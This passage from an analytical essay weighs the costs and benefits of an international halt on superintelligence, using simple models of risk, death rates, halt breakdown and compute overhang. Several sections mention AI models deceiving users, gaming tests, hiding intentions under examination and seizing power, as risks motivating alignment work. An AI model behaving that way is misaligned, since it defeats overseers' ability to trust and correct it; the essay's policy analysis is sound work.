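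Bostrom chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them. The plan also conflicts with MIRI's, because Scher and colleagues want to stop well before AGI. A developer that hurried to AGI would have to keep it contained while studying it and hope that its rivals paused too. Bostrom acknowledges that any lead the front-runner has is only a few months.

### How long it pays to wait

A simpler rule shows what the disagreement depends on. Let P(t) be the chance that superintelligence built after t years destroys humanity. Let m be the yearly chance of dying, or of some other catastrophe, that safe superintelligence would remove. The chance of a good outcome after waiting t years is

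e^(−mt) × (1 − P(t))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that building goes well. Another year of waiting lowers the chance of living to see a good outcome by about m(1 − P), the chance of dying that year and missing an outcome that would have been good. It also raises that chance by however much P falls that year. Delay is therefore worthwhile as long as P falls by more than m(1 − P) a year.

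Carlsmith uses an m of 0.75% for individuals, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If P is 50%, delay is worthwhile as long as P falls by more than 0.375 percentage points a year. For civilisation as a whole he uses an m of 0.1%, which corresponds to roughly a 10% chance per century of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. With that m, delay is worthwhile if P falls by more than 0.05 points a year. Carlsmith expects safety research to reduce P by much more than these thresholds for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

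Bostrom's 2.5% would raise the threshold to 1.25 points. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high, though he hasn't fully worked out why the two estimates differ. They probably differ because death rates rise with age. Few people alive today will die in the next year, but nearly all will die within a century. So 0.75% fits a short halt better, while 2.5% is more accurate for one that lasts most of a lifetime.

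The choice of m makes a large difference. For a starting risk of 50%, the rule gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | m = 2.5% (Bostrom) | m = 0.75% (individuals) | m = 0.1% (civilisation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 16 years | 170 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 19 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |

The rule also shows how much risk is worth accepting. If P falls by a tenth of its value each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19% with Bostrom's m, 7% with Carlsmith's figure for individuals and 1% with his figure for civilisation. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) works through an earlier version of the civilisation case. It points out that people who care mainly about their own survival have a higher m, and so will take bigger risks than are best for humanity. An ageing leader who hoped to live to see superintelligence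 might want it sooner than the public should.

Carlsmith criticises some supporters of a halt for ignoring this trade-off. They talk as though restraint would be worthwhile even if the risk were 1% or less, or would resume development only after something like a formal proof of safety. The rule suggests that they could wait too long, but also that too much caution would do fairly little harm to civilisation. Ten unnecessary years of delay would add about one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe from other causes. The harm to individuals would be much greater, since about 7% of people would die in that time at the death rate Carlsmith uses.

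### What the rule leaves out

Whether a ten-year halt leaves people better off depends on how much researchers lower P during it, and P may not fall at all. If P stayed at 50%, an individual's chance of a good outcome would drop from 50% to 46%. If research halved P to 25%, that chance would rise to 70%.

The background danger could change too. Carlsmith thinks the risk of a biological catastrophe may be rising as AI spreads the necessary skills, and a halt would leave people facing that risk without help from better AI. If this tripled the figure for civilisation to 0.3%, P would have to fall by 0.15 points a year rather than 0.05, which is still not much. But m includes only the danger that superintelligence would remove, and Carlsmith thinks the first years after its creation might also be dangerous.

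The rule also doesn't account for a halt that fails. Bostrom worries that unused chips or methods could build up during a halt, creating an overhang that makes progress unusually fast once the halt ends. P might then be higher after the halt than before it. He also lists ways merely campaigning for a pause could backfire. If the warnings went unheeded and no disaster followed, people might ignore later warnings. If a pause came too early and looked pointless, they might refuse another one when they needed it.

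People's interests also conflict in ways that a single value of m hides. With P at 50%, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should want to wait only if the risk is falling by more than five points a year. For a healthy 20-year-old, the threshold is about 0.035 points a year. Bostrom infers that old, sick and poor people generally have reason to want superintelligence sooner. If governments gave extra weight to people who are badly off, as many theories of social welfare recommend, the best delay would be shorter.

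But people judge AI by more than how long they expect to live. The mathematician Olle Häggström, at 58, has more to gain from haste than most people, but in *Full speed ahead* he finds Bostrom's argument for it abhorrent. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours waiting longer, but said that people also want their parents to live, which favours hurrying.

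### Future generations

The most common objection to Bostrom is that he leaves out everyone who isn't alive yet. Carlsmith calls this a glaring moral omission. Another critic in the online discussion argued that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this view all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, and wants to know what it implies. He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might exist in future millennia. The critic answered that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change well beyond the lifetimes of today's voters, and that hardly any politician would be indifferent to human extinction even if everyone alive now could live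 out a happy life.

Both are probably right about what governments do, because someone can care less about future people and still care about them. On Carlsmith's figures, with P at 50%, how much future generations matter affects the decision to delay only if P is falling by between 0.05 and 0.375 percentage points a year. If it is falling by half a point a year, even somebody who cares only about people alive today should want to wait. The moral disagreement matters more as the risk gets lower, because research then has less risk left to remove.

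### Narrower AI and uncertain benefits

People would lose less from a halt if AI that stays legal could provide many of the same benefits. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes giving up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and building what he calls tool AI instead. A program that designs drugs, for instance, doesn't need the ability to run a company or pursue goals of its own. The draft treaty would allow some tool AI through its exemptions for medical technology and other specific uses.

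Narrower AI could also make waiting safer. If it halved the death rate, m would halve too, and people could accept a longer halt. In Bostrom's more extreme example, a 50-year delay might be reasonable if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, because the delay would carry less risk of death than ten years does now.

Carlsmith thinks replacing advanced AI with narrow tools would be harder than Aguirre hopes. Some of the most valuable work, such as choosing which experiments to run and interpreting surprising results, may need exactly the combination of abilities that Aguirre would give up. A system that could do all of medical research might also be able to do AI research. Narrower AI would probably provide some of what people want from superintelligence, but nobody knows how much.

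Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, partly because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials. The same could be true of superintelligence, since even an excellent drug takes time to test and to reach everyone who needs it. But a fixed delay doesn't change the best time to build superintelligence, because the delay would be the same whenever it was built.

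Doubts about whether the benefits would come at all matter more, though less than people might expect. Suppose safe superintelligence had a 5% chance of extending the average remaining life to 1,400 years, and otherwise left it at 40. The expected average would be 108 years, and in Bostrom's simplest model building now would still be better than never building at any risk below 63%. A small chance of a very long life outweighs almost everything else in such a calculation, which is a good reason not to base policy on the calculation alone.

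In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on their book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares advise people who want to escape death to sign up for brain preservation, in the hope that future technology can revive them. They think this offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence and doesn't endanger anyone else. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a possible cure.

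The question about consent is a good one, since Bostrom works out what would extend people's lives rather than what they would choose. Brain preservation is a weaker answer to his argument. Carlsmith points out that even a 50% chance of revival would only halve a person's background risk of death, and he thinks the real chance is well below that. As he understands it, the preservation company Alcor has not shown that its methods preserve the connections between brain cells.

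### Whether a pause could become permanent

People would lose far more from a halt if it never ended. Bostrom describes how a pause meant to be brief might become a permanent ban without anyone deciding on one. Officials might say "not today" on the agreed date and on each later one. Or each generation of leaders might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades. Competition would normally end such delays, but a strictly enforced global halt would remove that competition.

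wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay from 30 November, makes an economic version of the argument. wolajacy thinks that AI progress depends on two things, cheaper computing and growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and is easily frightened off, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest, in which only the gradual fall in the cost of computing would drive progress. wolajacy concludes that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

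A pause could well cause a crash in AI investment, but the crash wouldn't be permanent. If governments ended the halt because researchers had made superintelligence safe, investors would have a strong reason to return, since it would be an extremely valuable product. The concern about lasting damage is stronger for the most drastic designs. MIRI's draft restricts research into better AI chips, so the cost of AI computing might not keep falling. If the world had followed Krueger's plan to dismantle the supply chain, rebuilding it might take more than a decade.

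Twenty days before that essay appeared, Grace wrote that there is little risk of a halt lasting an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it would be so wonderful. She finds the opposite view so strange that she wonders whether she is missing something.

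She may be overlooking that people can remember the benefits of a technology and still fail to allow it, as her own example of the long American ban on strep A vaccine trials suggests. But that ban eventually ended, which supports her claim that a halt is unlikely to last forever. Few leading supporters of a halt want it to be permanent. Bostrom observes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

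How much this fear should count against a halt depends on the risk of building now. Suppose a 20-year halt would reduce P from 50% to 10%, and that a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction, which is a much harsher view than most people would take. Using Carlsmith's 0.1% for civilisation, the halt is worthwhile unless the chance that it becomes permanent is more than 43%. If the same halt would reduce P from 10% to 2%, a 7% chance of permanence is enough to make it not worthwhile. So the fear is a strong reason to oppose a halt only for people who already think the risk from AI is fairly low.

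### Concentrated power

A halt could reduce people's political freedom as well as slow medical progress. Carlsmith's greatest concern about restraining AI is that it might concentrate power, though he worries less about ordinary domestic regulation. The American aviation regulator can certify aircraft without building any, and several companies can still compete to make them. An AI regulator could likewise tell companies when to stop or continue without controlling powerful AI itself.

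This separation is much harder to maintain between countries, because rivals have no neutral body they would trust with their secrets. Countries might therefore merge their AI projects, or one country might become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. In either case, the people deciding whether AI development could continue might also control the most powerful AI. Carlsmith is especially worried about plans that rely on one country or alliance, even a democratic one, using AI to gain military dominance.

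MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem because the body that enforces the halt doesn't build frontier AI. But the United States and China would each have a veto over its decisions, and its members could attack data centres in countries that had never agreed to the rules. Being confident that a ban on research was being followed would also require close monitoring of researchers, which could continue after the reason for it had passed. Bostrom warns that a control apparatus built to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. He adds that an exemption for national security might move AI work into the military, where it would be less visible to the public and more useful to a group planning a coup.

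MIRI replies that racing would concentrate power more. This is persuasive if somebody can control superintelligence, because the first company or government to build it might gain an advantage over everyone else that no inspector or treaty official would have. Carlsmith agrees that AI development already threatens to concentrate power, in companies as well as governments. He adds that a halt could give countries time to strengthen checks and balances, and that even governments unconvinced by the alignment problem might join a halt to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy.

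The reply is weaker if several developers would otherwise stay roughly level, because power might then be more widely spread without a halt than under one run by two governments. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring them to be transparent, and giving their powers an expiry date. An expiry date would also make a permanent ban less likely, but it could force people to resume development before they knew how to do so safely.

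### Losing ground to authoritarian states

Carlsmith also worries that restraint could help authoritarian countries overtake democracies, and in the worst case gain permanent military and economic dominance. Democracies might regulate their own companies while their rivals carried on. An international halt might let a country that was behind catch up. Joint decisions about when to resume could require the leading country to share its methods.

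A halt that bound everyone equally would avoid the first of these dangers and reduce the second. It would still affect countries unevenly if some could cheat more easily than others. Journalists and whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret project in a democracy than they were in the Soviet Union. Strong verification would therefore protect democracies in particular.

Some supporters of a halt dismiss the danger of permanent authoritarian rule because they think extinction would be incomparably worse than tyranny, or because they doubt that anyone could control superintelligence. The second reason has some force, since a dictator who built a superintelligence that nobody could control would die along with everyone else. But Carlsmith doesn't think people can be confident enough of either claim to ignore the danger.

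A rough calculation shows when the political danger of a halt should rule it out. Suppose a surviving world led by democracies is worth 1, one led by an authoritarian state is worth 0.4, and a halt would raise the chance of authoritarian leadership, if humanity survives, from 20% to 40%. If the halt also cut the risk of extinction from 50% to 25%, the expected value would rise from 0.44 to 0.57. If it cut the risk from 10% to 5%, the expected value would fall from 0.79 to 0.72. Two governments that agree on every political danger of a halt could therefore disagree about whether to accept one, because they differ on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone.

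## Whether alignment is needed in the end

Every estimate of what a halt would gain assumed that superintelligence becomes safer to build while people wait. That happens only if somebody works out how to build it more safely. If nobody does, the danger will be the same when the halt ends. Premise 2 of the argument, that the danger does not arise if nobody builds superintelligence, therefore holds only while the halt lasts.

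Most supporters of a halt accept that alignment is needed in the end. Scher and colleagues say their agreement would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people have ways to deal with its risks. The AI Futures Project's plan also ends with superintelligence, once researchers are confident they can align it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

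### The conditions for ending a halt

Scher and colleagues suggest requiring an alignment field with a years-long record of success and a consensus that its methods work. They also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and the spread of AI, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds cautiously. They leave the exact conditions open to debate, and world leaders might also want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and international instability first.

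Producing the record of success and the consensus required to end the halt would mean solving the alignment problem. Step 4 of the argument is that no unsolved research problem stands in the way. A supporter could correctly reply that step 4 is about starting a halt, which doesn't require solving alignment. But then a halt is a fix only for as long as it lasts, and ending it still requires solving the research problem.

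The conditions might also be impossible to meet. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* considers a rule requiring companies to prove their systems safe before release. It doubts that they could do so within decades, or perhaps even centuries, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. A record of success and a consensus are easier to achieve than a proof, but researchers could build a long record on weak systems and still not know whether their methods would work on much stronger ones.

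Nobody knows how long this would take. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would prepare for a long halt and let leaders shorten it later. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, they expect leaders to want at least several years to work on the other problems.

A halt could also end before anyone met the conditions. Scher and colleagues point out that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. If they chose to build, they would have to use whatever alignment methods existed by then.

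### Never building

Only a permanent ban would avoid the alignment problem altogether. Suppose that a halt has a yearly chance b of breaking down, perhaps because a member leaves or a covert project succeeds. The chance that it survives T years is

(1 − b)ᵀ

If b is 2%, the halt has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and a 13% chance of lasting 100. If b is 0.2%, the chances are 90% and 82%.

b could fall over time. The early years are probably the most dangerous, because there would still be hidden chips, experienced researchers and companies hoping to resume. Later, governments could fit reliable monitoring devices to chips and learn from early breaches. Researchers would move into other work, and fewer businesses would depend on building the next model. Carlsmith lists strengthening the halt itself among the possible uses of the time it buys.

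If people kept reinforcing a halt in this way, it might last indefinitely. If b starts at 2% and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, the later years add so little risk that the halt has about a 67% chance of never breaking down. If b falls by a tenth each year instead, the chance is about 82%.

This works only if b keeps falling towards zero. If it levelled off at 0.2%, the halt would have less than a 14% chance of lasting a thousand years. Secret improvements in training methods could also push b up, as could leaders who had never seen dangerous AI and wondered why their predecessors had worried. Carlsmith adds that a change of leadership could take a country out of the agreement.

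Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake because of what people would lose. He also thinks it won't be an option, because real efforts at restraint will be too imperfect. A permanent ban would need permanent restrictions, which would be hard to sustain and perhaps dangerous in themselves. Nobody can be sure of this, since it is a judgement about politics over centuries, but anyone who relies on a permanent ban has to be confident that it would last.

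Alignment research can make even a fragile halt worthwhile. Suppose researchers have a yearly chance s of solving alignment during the halt. The chance that they succeed before the halt breaks down is approximately

s / (s + b)

| Yearly chance of solving alignment | Alignment comes first if b is 2% | Alignment comes first if b is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 96% |
| 1% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 33% |

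Without alignment research, s is zero, so a breakdown always comes first even if b is very small, unless b keeps falling. A breakdown might not kill everyone, because governments might restore the halt in time, but each one gives somebody a chance to build superintelligence without knowing how to align it.

### What researchers could do during a halt

Theory is the easiest work to continue during a halt, because it doesn't require training anything. People could study how a goal might go wrong when a very capable system pursues it, or what would count as good evidence that a system was safe. Some of this work has to happen in sequence, because one result suggests the next question. Hiring more people speeds that up only slightly, so extra years could help more than extra staff.

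Researchers could also look for the internal causes of an existing model's behaviour, or try to stop it from lying and exploiting loopholes. Much of this would fit within the draft treaty's limits. By a standard estimate, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Adjusting a model with 10 billion parameters on a billion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what the draft lets anyone use without telling the authorities.

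The ban on research could be a bigger obstacle to alignment work than the limit on training. The draft prohibits research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful. Officials would have to decide which projects counted as alignment. If they were strict, they would block some of the work the halt was meant to make time for, but if they were lenient, people could do banned research by calling it alignment.

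According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence, then have the enhanced people work on alignment, because they doubt that even today's geniuses can solve it.

Carlsmith expects this to take well over a decade if it relies on biological brains. Scientists would have to develop the technique and create the enhanced people, who would then do the research at the speed of human thought. Suppose it took 30 years, partly because the enhanced people had to grow up. A halt with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have only a 55% chance of lasting that long. Enhanced people might also seek power for themselves, so the plan could reproduce some of the danger it was meant to avoid.

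Whole brain emulation, copying the working structure of a person's brain into a computer, might be faster once it existed, because the copies could run quickly and in large numbers. Carlsmith thinks trustworthy emulations are still quite far away, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on them. Adding many more people could make a big difference. The emulations would also need a lot of computing power, so this plan would be hard to combine with a halt that gets rid of the chips.

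### Automating alignment research

Carlsmith prefers to have AI do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. A halt would then have to leave enough chips for this work and allow access to models capable enough to help.

Scher and colleagues think using AI to solve alignment might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. An AI weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and a stronger one is more likely to be misaligned. People would also have to either align the AIs doing the research or get useful work out of AIs that were trying to deceive them.

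The team that OpenAI disbanded aimed to automate alignment research, and in late 2025 this was a key focus of a team at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues complained then that AI companies had not published detailed plans for doing it. Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people have a good enough chance of building safe and effective AIs to do the research that this is generally a better option than brain emulation, which depends more on slow biological experiments.

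AI is likely to help most with alignment problems that already have a measure of success, because an agent can try a method, check the score and try another. The hardest part of aligning superintelligence has no such measure, since nobody has a score that shows whether a system would seize power once it could.

People might therefore have to choose the problems and judge the results while AI ran many of the experiments. Suppose choosing and judging make up 20% of the work. Even if AI did the other 80% instantly, research would go only five times as fast, turning a 20-year programme into a four-year one. That would still help a lot if the halt was likely to be short.

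Waiting to halt until AI is better at research would conflict with the draft treaty, which is meant to take effect before AI can automate much of AI research. A halt that began in time would leave people with AI that is less capable at research but also less dangerous. Officials might also struggle to let AI do alignment research while stopping it from doing banned research, because both involve writing code, training models and comparing scores.

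### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

One objection to halting now is that researchers need more capable models to study. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they mostly did theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. Since then they have observed real models deceiving users and gaming tests. If development had stopped in 2019, they might have spent years on the wrong problems.

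The argument is much stronger for 2019 than for 2026. Existing models already misbehave in ways that developers can't reliably prevent, so researchers have plenty to study. But they may eventually learn most of what they can from today's models. Some failures may appear only in systems that can plan over long periods or recognise every test, and a method that works on a weaker system may fail on a stronger one.

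Supporters of a permanent stop can't answer this objection by offering more time, because studying the same models for longer may bring diminishing returns. Theory and human enhancement might still bring progress, but neither would show whether a method works in practice.

Carlsmith therefore thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause during which researchers solve alignment once and for all. He would prefer rules that apply again at each new level of capability. Developers would stop, study their existing systems, meet a safety standard and then take a limited step. The standard could change with the situation. If covert projects were catching up, for instance, it might make sense to accept more risk to stay ahead of them.

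This would give researchers stronger models to study without letting developers go straight to superintelligence. It would also require somebody to decide many times, rather than once, whether the next step was safe.

### Approval to resume

Approval to resume is a procedure for deciding that a further step in capability is safe enough to take. Carlsmith calls it green-lighting and thinks it is manageable within one country. A company would give a government regulator a safety case, which is a documented argument that its next system is safe. The regulator would see the company's secret methods but would not share them with competitors.

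Between rivals this becomes much harder, even if both sincerely want it to work. Suppose the United States wants to train a more capable model and has to convince an international body that the model is safe. The body's experts may need to know how the model works and how its developers will train it. If some of those experts come from China, or secretly work for it, the United States will expect its methods to leak. China would have the same worry about its own safety cases.

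Each leak could also shorten the halt by helping covert projects. Suppose training efficiency used to triple every year, and a research ban has slowed that progress to a tenth of its former rate. A leaked method that tripled efficiency would then give a covert project ten years of progress at the slower rate, compared with one year if there were no ban. So the better a halt suppresses research, the more a covert project gains from each method that an approved project reveals.

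Carlsmith considers several ways out:

- Countries could share their methods freely. There would be nothing left to leak, but the leading country would give up its advantage in algorithms, and covert projects could use everything.
- They could have no approval procedure and simply stop. This protects secrets, but it provides no way to end the halt safely, and Carlsmith thinks countries would be less likely to accept it.
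- One coalition could impose the halt on its rivals and approve only its own projects. It would not have to show its methods to its enemies, but it would gain a great deal of power over them.
- AI could examine a safety case and report only the verdict, or countries could find experts whom all of them trusted to be neutral.

The last option would be the best, but it depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Both sides would have to trust the AI that did the examining, and establishing that trust is a version of the alignment problem. Sharing safety research is easier, because researchers can often publish how to test a model without revealing how to build one.

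The globally monitored project that Scher and colleagues suggest would avoid some of this difficulty, since countries would not have to judge one another's projects. But it would put all the methods in one place, where any member could try to steal them, and it would concentrate power.

Even with complete openness, the two governments might disagree about whether a system was safe. The draft lets either the United States or China block a decision, and a country that was behind could use its veto to demand the leader's methods or gain time. A country that thought its rival was blocking approval for either reason might leave the agreement, so a bad approval procedure could raise the yearly chance of a breakdown.

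### What builds up while development stops

The size of the overhang of unused chips and methods after a halt would depend on what governments had restricted. If they limited large training runs but let factories keep making chips for existing uses, a developer could later put many more chips into one run. If research also continued, better methods would let each of those chips do more.

The table shows the gains in methods and chips that could still build up during a five-year halt. It assumes that methods would otherwise improve threefold a year, that a research ban cuts this rate to a tenth, and that the stock of chips doubles each year unless governments freeze it. The last column converts the gain into years of progress at a pre-halt pace of fourfold growth in computing power and threefold improvement in methods each year.

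| What governments restrict | Gain from methods | Gain from chips | Combined gain | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 243× | 32× | About 7,800× | 3.6 |
| Training runs and chip supply | 243× | None | 243× | 2.2 |
| Training runs and research | 1.7× | 32× | About 55× | 1.6 |
| All three | 1.7× | None | 1.7× | 0.2 |

A halt that restricts only chips and training therefore leaves a large overhang of methods. One that also stops research leaves very little overhang, if governments cap chip production too. The methods figures in the first two rows are probably too high, because researchers could not test their ideas in large training runs during the halt, and some would not work.

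Even in the first row, AI would be less capable after five years than if nobody had halted, because it would have made 3.6 years of progress instead of five. The danger is that this progress might arrive in one or two training runs. Researchers would then have no intermediate models to study, and a developer could pass the point where a model became dangerous without noticing. Carlsmith also worries about how such sudden progress would affect a society that had not adapted to it.

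Governments could reduce this danger by restarting slowly. Tripling the training limit every six months would raise it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three years, and researchers could study each generation of models before the next. Governments could raise the limit more slowly if methods had improved a lot. But this works only for a planned restart. If the agreement collapsed, each country would have reason to use all its computing power at once.

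An overhang might also make a halt harder to end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that people would expect the jump in capabilities and hesitate to lift the restrictions. The longer they waited, the larger the overhang would become, so they might keep renewing the pause. This argument applies mainly to a halt that lets chips or methods accumulate, so Grace may still be right that a halt is unlikely to last extremely long. The risk of an indefinite pause is another reason to restrict both chips and methods from the start.

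The AI winter that wolajacy expects would shrink the overhang, because companies that had lost their investors would buy fewer chips and do less research. Restarting would be slow at first. But existing chips and published methods would remain, and a government that wanted superintelligence for military reasons would not need private investors.

### Dividing the effort

People who want to reduce the danger still have to choose between working on alignment and working to slow AI down. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated this choice on LessWrong in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, published on 28 November. They traded statements in private and revised them in response to each other until both were willing to stop. By their own account, they persuaded each other on many points and their positions "converged a lot", unlike in their previous debate.

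Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026) briefly describes the two positions. Barlark is a satirical site written by an AI, so its details deserve some caution. It describes cousin_it as arguing that activism for a slowdown is undervalued and that some money should move towards it, because companies act faster than society and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader helped make cars safer without working on car technology. Herd argues that the answer depends on the particular project and that broad arguments for one side can't settle it. Both ended up favouring work on slowing AI and on alignment, along with better models for deciding between them.

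Barlark also reports a claim that some alignment work could do harm by hiding evidence of misalignment. If developers fix the visible failures, people may see fewer warnings and become less cautious. Someone in the exchange apparently compares refusing to do the work until the last minute, so that warnings can happen, to playing chicken with the headlights off. The claim has some force for work that only makes a model look better behaved, but it is much weaker for work that finds hidden failures, since that gives campaigners better evidence.

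According to Barlark, the exchange suggests that fewer than 5% of alignment researchers should publicly quit AI companies in protest, with more departures among people who make AI more capable. If everyone who was worried left, only optimists would remain to make the decisions. A few public resignations could alert people without emptying the safety teams, though the 5% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement.

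Herd's top priority is reportedly to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems. If they do, researchers could meet the conditions for ending a halt sooner, and if they don't, campaigners would have a stronger case for starting one and keeping it going.

Once a halt exists, the earlier formula can roughly guide how to divide people between alignment research and campaigning to keep the halt in place. If s is 5% and b is 2%, alignment has a 71% chance of coming first. Doubling s to 10% raises this to 83%, and so does halving b to 1%. The next person should therefore work on whichever rate they can change by the larger percentage, but nobody has measured which one that is. Before a halt exists, campaigners also have to bring one about, and alignment research would still be useful if they failed. Carlsmith thinks working only on a ban makes more sense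 for people who are highly confident that humanity needs a ban lasting several decades to survive, but he doesn't think anyone should be that confident.
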